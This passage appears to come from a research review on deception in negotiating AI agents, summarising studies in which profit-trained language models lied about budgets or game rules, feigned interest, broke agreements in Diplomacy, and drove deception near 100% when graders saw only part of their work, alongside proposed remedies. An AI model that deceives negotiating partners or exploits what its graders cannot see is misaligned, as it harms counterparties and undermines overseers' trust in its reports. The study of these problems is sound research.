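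In the joint version, the same weights were trained to play both roles, so each side's partner was learning too. When both sides used the trained model, the splits were uneven, prices moved toward the seller in most conditions, and more negotiations failed. With CISPO and an uninformed seller, total gains fell from 90.0% to 83.1% of what was available. When neither side was informed, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, while the buyer's hardly changed with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO.

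Joint training also tests the idea that deception stays profitable because the partner is frozen. If so, a partner that learns should become more suspicious, but when neither side was informed, the buyers became slightly more trusting, by about 0.15 points. The test is limited because it trained one small model in one kind of game, and the same judge scored both trust and honesty.

That judge may have been reacting to the offers as well as the words. Miceli-Barone and colleagues print the first messages from two negotiations over five kilograms of salt, which the seller could afford to sell for $4.52. Both sellers promised a fair price, but the untrained one asked for $5.50 and scored 2 for honesty, while the jointly trained one asked for $7.00 and scored 0. The trained seller's printed message contains no claim about its lowest price. That negotiation ran for another round, so the seller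 could have lied later, but the researchers say that training changed the offers more than the language.

The untrained partners' scores raise the same doubt. After the buyer was trained with GRPO, the untrained seller's honesty score fell by 0.11 in one condition, and after the seller was trained with GRPO, the untrained buyer's trust score rose by 0.46. The untrained partners may have responded differently to a tougher opponent, or the judge may have read the same kinds of messages differently once the prices became lopsided.

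The size of the drop in honesty also depended on how the reward was calculated. The table's figures come from a reward that used only the rank order of the 16 outcomes. When the researchers trained the buyer on the profits themselves, its honesty score fell by 0.18 with CISPO instead of 0.36, and by 0.30 with GRPO instead of 0.35. Profit training lowered the score every time, but the evidence that it taught the model to make more false statements is weaker than the evidence that it taught the model to demand more.

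### What other profit-trained negotiators learned

A larger model learned to make a plainly false claim in an experiment that did not measure honesty. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products listed on Amazon. The seller was a frozen copy of the same model, and the software stopped it from selling below cost. The buyer's reward was the share of the available savings it captured. It got nothing without a deal and a penalty if it went over its budget.

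The buyer's behavior went through four phases:

1. In the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open with much lower offers.
2. By about round 20, its offers had become so low that many sellers walked away.
3. It then raised its opening offers a little, and the deals came back.
4. From round 30 to round 60, it lowered them again and kept negotiating for longer, while still closing about 90% of possible deals.

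On products the buyer had not seen before, training raised its share of the savings in completed deals from 24% to 84%. GPT-5.4, which had no such training, got 44%. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer got 41%, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer, although the trained buyer closed only 75% of the deals. Its tactics therefore also worked on a partner other than the frozen one it had trained with.

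Liu and colleagues credit the fourth phase to increasingly sophisticated persuasion. In their example, a bottle of cologne cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer could pay up to $56. The untrained buyer offered $50, then truthfully told the seller that its maximum budget was $56, and paid $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". After offering $25, it offered $30 and said it could "go no higher", and the seller accepted.

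The buyer's last claim was false, since it still had $26 to spare, and would score 0 on the honesty scale from the bread and rice experiment. But the claim may not have affected the price. The seller had named the final price of $30 in response to the buyer's very low opening offer of $10, falsely saying it couldn't go lower. Liu and colleagues did not test the trained buyer's offers without its messages, so their results don't show whether it gained from persuasion or from patient, aggressive bidding.

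*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* gives more evidence that the offers matter. In its tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, compared with about twice for the other models, then conceded quickly enough to close 96% of the deals that could benefit both sides. It captured 77% of the gains in those deals. When o3 was the buyer and no price could benefit both sides, its opponents accepted a loss in 5% of games, and GPT-4.1 accepted one in 11.5% of its games against o3.

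The same study trained two smaller Qwen3 models, first by imitating successful negotiations and then by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the extra profit. The study kept binding offers separate from messages so that a program could score every outcome without interpreting the conversation. It measured profits, deal rates and unprofitable agreements, but not whether the agents' messages were true.

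Of these three projects that trained models on profit, then, only Miceli-Barone and colleagues' measured honesty before and after.

### Feigned interest still lacks a count

Haggling over the price of one product can't reproduce the 2017 result, because an agent has no unwanted item to ask for and then give up. Researchers have used language models in the original item-division game, but mostly to improve their scores. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) describes two such efforts from 2024. Hua and colleagues gave models a step-by-step procedure that improved their play, and Liao and colleagues found that self-play could substantially improve models' results in games of this kind.

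Abdulhai and colleagues measured deception in dialogues from the item-division game and other conversations, but their measures cover every kind of misleading talk. No published study appears to report how often language models ask for an item they don't value and later trade it away. Lewis and colleagues also left out this figure in 2017.

Negotiations over several issues would make such a count possible. In Cosentino and colleagues' experiment, a buyer and seller settled ten terms of a car sale, including the price, color, warranty and delivery date. The researchers knew how much each agent valued every term, and they recorded each offer along with the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. A program could search those records for agents that demanded an option they didn't want and then traded it for something they did want. The written reasoning might also show whether the agent had planned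 the concession, which nobody could tell from the 2017 network.

### Talk prevents collisions

Language models can benefit from cheap talk. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents bought supplies such as wood, stone and gold from a shared stock. Each had three private projects that needed different supplies and earned different rewards. Each agent could send up to five messages before they chose their purchases at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the stock of any supply, both scored zero for that round.

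In the most competitive version, the best joint score was about half of what the two agents could have earned if each had had the stock to itself. Talk raised pairs' results in this version from 18.0% to 63.2% of the best joint score. When the agents' goals were fully compatible, talk raised results from 56.8% to 87.2%.

Most of the improvement in the competitive version came from avoiding excess orders. Orders stayed within the stock in 21.8% of rounds without talk and 69.5% of rounds with it. Because a round with an excess order scores zero, the rounds that stayed within the stock must have averaged about 83% of the best joint score without talk and 91% with it. If talk had only made excess orders less frequent, the average score across all rounds would still have risen from 18.0% to about 57% of the best joint score.

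The agents therefore benefited mainly from telling each other what they were going to take. Even selfish agents have some reason to be honest about this, since both lose if their orders clash, as in the 2017 game. So the large gain from talk doesn't show that claims about an item's value were honest or useful.

Each agent was self-interested in that it was instructed to maximize its own total reward, but unlike Cao and colleagues' agents, it had not been trained on the game's score alone. A model that has learned to be helpful and cooperative may share information even when instructed to put itself first. According to a model judge, the agents volunteered details of their projects in 56% of rounds and used threatening language in 2.4%.

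The agents also played four rounds together, which could have given them a reason to protect their reputations. In half of the games, the researchers erased one agent's memory after every round. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash then reached the best joint outcome about 6 to 8 percentage points less often, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it slightly more often. Memory therefore explains little of the large gain from talk.

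The judge found that agents abandoned an agreement in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of those with an excess order. Some agents seemed to forget a split they had proposed themselves and worked out a new plan. Others proposed a plan, then switched to purchases with a higher potential reward for themselves after their partner accepted it. The researchers treat both patterns as failures to keep track of a shared plan, although the second looks like a broken promise. They leave it to future work to separate confusion from calculated betrayal.

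To test whether missing information was limiting the agents' performance, the researchers showed one pair of models each other's projects before they talked. The pair's joint score rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the best possible, but they reached the best joint outcome no more often and abandoned agreements almost as often as before. They also repeated an earlier, inferior division about twice as often. Accurate information helped a little, but the agents' larger problem was agreeing on a good plan and sticking to it.

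### Knowing what a partner wants

The car negotiations tested more directly whether an agent can benefit from true information. Cosentino and colleagues gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of what mattered to the other side, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B. They scored each agent's result from 0 for its worst acceptable deal to 1 for its ideal deal.

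| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors and the seller's loss is about 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence that the seller's information helped the buyer is stronger than the evidence that it hurt the seller.

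The agents understood the information. The researchers used a language model to assess the agents' written reasoning and found that, by the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than 70% of the preferences they mentioned. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, so they were learning something from the conversation. But sellers tended to use what they knew to please the buyer. When the two wanted different options for a feature such as the model or the interior, they settled on the buyer's choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave in did not get a noticeably higher price.

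The final price had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The first price proposed predicted it much better, as opening offers also seemed to do in the rice and bread games. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents, before each offer, to write down what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. Deals became no more efficient, and the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%.

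Agents given accurate information about a partner used it to reach slightly better joint outcomes, but they did not reliably use it to get more for themselves. When both sides were informed, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148. A partner has less reason to hide the truth from a model that doesn't exploit it, so language models may be able to talk more openly than cheap-talk theory would allow for agents that always pursue their own advantage. Training models on profit could teach them to exploit what their partners reveal, which would give partners more reason to hide it.

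### Judges and instructions

The honesty figures depend on model judges whose reliability varies or is unknown. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a single judge, GPT-5.2, also one of the five models they tested, and they report no comparison with human ratings. Zhu and colleagues checked their judges against other models and human annotators. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* compared its judge with people on 40 rounds. For all but one label, agreement was at least about 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is enough to spot broad patterns but leaves many individual labels in doubt.

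A program can check some claims without a judge. For example, it can compare a seller's statement that it can't go below $2.30 with instructions that set its limit at $1.32. Counting such false statements would give a narrower measure of lying that isn't affected by high asking prices. This measure would miss a remark like the one about flour and time, which misleads without stating a limit.

A second problem is that the agents' instructions sometimes suggested the behavior under study. Liu and colleagues' instructions for buyers included an example message with the words "I'm tight on budget" and a request for a price of $10. The trained buyer's opening message about the cologne was almost the same. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* showed every agent a sample of private reasoning that included the line "I should bluff." The instructions in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade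 with Private Information* recommended ambitious opening offers and pressure tactics.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues' instructions contained no such advice, but they did give each agent a character to play, such as a market vendor hoping for a modest profit. A model playing a vendor may talk about its costs the way vendors in its training data do. A false claim made for this reason is no less misleading to the partner, but its origin may differ from that of the 2017 agents' bluffs. Those agents had no instructions to follow, whereas a language model's bluff could come from its prompt. Running the same negotiations without the suggestive lines would test this.

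## What makes talk between negotiating agents worth believing?

A listener has reason to believe a message if lying would hurt the speaker more than it would help. In a single negotiation with free messages and hidden values, a speaker often loses nothing by lying. Repeated meetings, penalties for broken agreements, limits on what agents can claim, and different training can all change that. Most of these remedies work better for promises than for claims about value, because a partner can usually see whether an agent kept a promise but may never learn what an item was worth to that agent.

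### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose, in the earlier example with two hats, that an agent averages 7 points by being honest and scores 10 with a feint that its partner believes. If the partner finds out, it never again gives up more than one hat, which leaves the agent with 5 points per game. A feint therefore gains 3 points now and, if discovered, costs 2 points in every later game. Let d be the probability of discovery and δ the probability, after each game, that the two will meet again. The expected number of later games is δ/(1 − δ), so honesty pays when

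2d × δ/(1 − δ) > 3

If the partner always finds out, the agents need to expect more than 1.5 later games, so δ must be above 60%. If it finds out a quarter of the time, they need to expect more than six, and δ must be above 86%. If it never learns the agent's values, d is zero and no number of games is enough. The partner must also recognize the agent and remember what it did. Name tags made recognition possible in the 2018 study, but those agents could not remember what a partner had done.

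The best-known test of talk in repeated games between people and machines is *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018). Its program, S#, chooses among ready-made strategies, some of which propose a fair plan and punish a partner who departs from it. The chosen strategy also selects messages, such as "Let's cooperate", from a fixed list. According to Crandall and colleagues' 2017 preprint, the list had 19 messages, including threats and praise. S# also considers its partner's latest proposal when choosing a strategy.

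In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with each other and with S#, without knowing whether their partner was a person or the program. Allowing messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people played each other or S#. Pairs of S# programs cooperated even more consistently. Many people broke their word, whereas S# usually did what it had proposed because the same strategy produced its messages and its moves.

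The experiment shows that talk can help when players meet repeatedly. It doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on repetition, because Crandall and colleagues varied the messages but not whether players would meet again. S#'s designers linked its words to its plans, so it didn't learn to be honest from the threat of punishment. All players knew the payoffs, so they had no hidden values to misstate.

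Repeated play did less to encourage honesty in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), where language models played both experts, who knew which service a customer needed, and customers, who didn't. Playing 16 rounds instead of one brought most customers into the market, but the paper reports that the experts remained just as inclined to cheat them. Reputation had mixed effects on honesty. Giving the experts a concern for fairness or for the total gain almost eliminated dishonesty. A customer who can't tell whether a service was necessary is in much the same position as a negotiator who never sees the other side's values.

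As *The Confidence Game* (2026) notes, Joel Sobel showed in 1985 that a sender may be more honest in repeated encounters to build credibility. An agent could then use that credibility for one profitable lie near the end of the encounters.

### Punishing broken agreements

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies broken promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then move simultaneously. They often need each other's support, but the rules don't make them keep their agreements.

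The researchers started with agents that already played well without talking and gave them two ways to make agreements. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, two agents agree not to attack each other on the next turn if both propose it. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, each agent can propose an exact pair of moves to each of the other agents, then choose one of the proposals that involve it. Two agents have a deal if they choose the same proposal. To decide what to propose or accept, the agents simulate how the next turn might go with and without a deal.

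When agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to 1.56 times as often as silent ones under Mutual Proposal, and up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose. The researchers then introduced agents that could break agreements. The stronger kind, the Conditional Deviator, assumed its partner would keep the agreement and looked for the most profitable response, even if that meant breaking its own promise. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

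Kramár and colleagues tested two defenses. Some agents simply refused to deal with a player again after it broke an agreement, which reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, went on to choose moves that maximized

Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning, Vⱼ is the deviator's, and α is 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that one move gives the agent a 20% chance and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 18% and 15%. An ordinary agent picks the first move. A Sanctioning Agent picks the second, giving up two percentage points to cost the deviator fifteen. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, Conditional Deviators won much less often than they did.

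The researchers built a cleverer deviator that kept its agreements until breaking one offered a large enough gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds so that it won as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

| Result for the tuned deviator | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in win rate over Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
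| Average turn of first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |

Sanctions made the deviator keep almost all of its promises, but it still couldn't be trusted when trust mattered most. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement. That figure exaggerates the benefit of betrayal, because the deviator waited until its opponents were weak. It could also adjust only two thresholds, so a deviator with more freedom might have found a more successful pattern.

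Punishment puts the punishing agent at a disadvantage, especially when many players break agreements. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one. If the agents kept learning, they might stop punishing or start breaking agreements.

These sanctions work because every player sees the moves. In the item-division game, an agent could similarly punish a partner that promised to leave it the hat and then claimed the hat. To punish a false statement about what the hat was worth, the agent would need some way to check the statement.

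### Limiting how often an agent can make a claim

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) describes a way to encourage honesty about hidden values without checking any individual claim. The method combines many similar decisions and requires each agent's claims to match the expected frequency of its preferences. If each item has a 50% chance of being worth a lot to an agent, the agent must claim strong interest in exactly half of the items. A fixed rule then makes each decision as if the claims were true.

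In a simple example, agents A and B must divide four items. Each item is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2 points to each agent, independently of the others. The agent that claims the higher value gets the item, and a coin toss settles ties. Each agent must claim a value of 8 for exactly two items and 2 for the other two.

Suppose A's true values are 8, 8, 2 and 2, and A can't predict which items B will claim to value highly. A then has a 3/4 chance of getting an item it claims is worth 8 and a 1/4 chance of getting one it claims is worth 2. If it is honest, its average total is

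2 × 8 × 3/4 + 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 13

| Items for which A claims a value of 8 | A's average total |
|---|---|
| Both items worth 8 | 13 |
| One worth 8 and one worth 2 | 10 |
| Both items worth 2 | 7 |

Each exaggeration lowers A's score by 3 points because it uses up a claim A needed for a better item. Without the limit, A could claim 8 for all four items and average 15 if B still made only two such claims. B would have the same incentive. If both did this, coin tosses would decide every item, and A would average 10.

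The limit sometimes forces an agent to lie. If three items are worth 8 to A, it must understate one of them. An agent has to misstate an average of 19% of its values with four decisions and about 4% with 100. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced lies shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) had to loosen a bound in the original definition of approximate honesty, but confirmed that the share of lies falls toward zero.

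The method also works for sales. With enough linked deals, a buyer and seller can make nearly every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules this out for a single deal without a subsidy. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refinement that approaches this result much faster as the number of deals grows.

Under a similar limit, the 2017 agent could not have feigned interest in the worthless books without understating the value of the hats. Each agent's values for the whole pool added up to 10, but its requests did not have to reflect that. If the agent had been required to state values that added up to 10, claiming even one point for each of the four books would have left only 6 points for the two hats, or 3 each instead of the true 5.

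The drawback is that agents need an outside authority to count their claims and apply the rule, so their messages are no longer cheap talk. The authority must also know how often each preference should occur. An unlucky agent may want to leave. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of a seller whose goods turn out to be unusually valuable to it in all 500 linked deals, so it would lose by taking part. They let agents withdraw from the whole set but not from individual deals, because an agent could otherwise lie and then cancel the deals that turned out badly. If the decisions are spread over time, agents must also care enough about the later ones.

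### Rewarding the partner's success

Training can make agents' messages more credible by changing their rewards rather than restricting what they can say. When both agents are rewarded for their combined score, as in the 2018 study, neither gains by misleading the other, but a selfish partner can exploit an agent trained this way.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss in a simplified descendant of the 2018 game. Two language-model agents divide ten coins in each of several rounds. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents send one message each, then state at the same time how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.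 It then reveals both hands and both requests, so an agent can discover a lie before the next round.

The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each copy's own score, on the summed scores, or with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table gives average points per round.

| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
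| Summed scores | Summed scores | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed scores | Own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed scores | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The best possible average is 50 points each, which the agents get if all ten coins go to the winning hand every time. Agents trained on summed scores came very close to this when paired with each other but did badly against a selfish partner.

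The selfish pairs told each other their hands honestly, then both asked for all the coins. Neither agent used the information, so their honesty made no difference. This fits the argument about hidden proposals in the 2018 game and the finding by Noukhovitch and colleagues that communication emerges only when both agents benefit from it.

Advantage Alignment teaches an agent to return favors and retaliate. An action's "advantage" is how much better than usual it turned out for the agent. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at time t with

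A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ

Here A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, γ gives more weight to recent events, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If agent 1 has been doing well, the sum is positive and the extra term favors actions that help its partner. If agent 1 has been doing badly, the sum is negative and the term favors actions that hurt its partner.

The resulting agents cooperated fairly well with each other and lost little to selfish partners, but took advantage of more generous ones. Training was unreliable, as two of eight runs ended in greedy play and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, failed. The method needs both agents' scores during training, which a company training its own negotiator against a competitor's might not have. Learning to influence a partner can also do harm. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that language-model agents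 can be steered into being exploited as well as into cooperating.

### Training against a partner that retaliates

Piche and colleagues also trained a smaller, selfish agent against a frozen partner, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which they set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit its partner. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it could say the coins were worth more to it and ask its partner to take fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims.

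They then repeated the training with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent as the partner, and this time the selfish agent learned to cooperate. Both partners were frozen, so freezing alone doesn't make deception profitable. It depends on whether the partner's fixed behavior includes punishing an agent that takes too much.

Varied partners may help, but they weren't enough here. When the researchers trained agents against a mixture of their current and earlier versions but removed the Advantage Alignment term, every run ended in greedy play. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* recommends varied partners because an agent trained against one fixed opponent may learn tricks that work only on that opponent. Fixed partners are still common. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (October 2026), for example, trained its sellers against a frozen buyer.

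### Why a penalty for lying would miss the worthless books

A more direct remedy is to subtract points for false statements:

reward = score − λ × number of false statements

The weight λ sets the penalty for each false statement. This could discourage claims such as a false lowest price. But the 2017 agent made no false statement in the conversation about the worthless books, so it would have kept all 10 points.

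The penalty could encourage feints. Suppose λ is 2, an honest request for the hats averages 7 points, and an agent can get 10 either by falsely saying that it values the books or by demanding them and then giving them up. The lie now earns 8 points and the feint still earns 10, so training would favor the feint. Agents would make fewer false statements but mislead their partners just as often. Penalizing false statements may also do little to change agents like those of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose honesty scores fell after profit training even though their offers changed more than their language.

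Training against lies works in some settings. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents whose employers would benefit if the agents denied customers something they were owed. The researchers first checked that each model knew what the customer was entitled to, to avoid mistaking ignorance for lying. Fine-tuning for honesty significantly reduced the rate of lying. But the test counts a lie only when the judge can quote a false claim by the agent, so it would miss an agent that feigns interest only through its demands.

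Abdulhai and colleagues instead penalized a model for its listener's false beliefs. They trained it as a seller persuading a buyer to visit a house. It scored 0.11 for misleading the buyer, compared with 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned version, but its task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Honesty may not have caused that drop, because a model they trained only to do well at the task also scored 0.40. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues gave a better compromise, with 0.25 for misleading the buyer and 0.52 on the task.

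Penalizing an agent for making its partner's beliefs less accurate could catch a feint, depending on when those beliefs are measured. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure would not penalize the agent if the human ended the conversation slightly closer to the truth, as in the earlier example with invented figures. Measuring beliefs after every message would catch the effect of the opening demand, but the trainer would need a good model of how real partners form beliefs.

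The grader must also see enough to recognize the deception. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports that training for success drove deception rates to nearly 100% on tasks where raters saw only part of what an agent did, and that a changed evaluation method brought them close to zero. A grader that read only the conversation about the books would have the same difficulty, because the demand looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the agent's values.

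In a simulated game, the trainer knows what each item is worth to the agent and could penalize every request for a worthless one. This would stop feigned interest without measuring beliefs or intentions. It would also punish agents that were only greedy or careless, and a partner that knew the rule could infer that the agent valued everything it asked for. The agent would then have less room to bargain, because its partner could tell when it was conceding something it valued.
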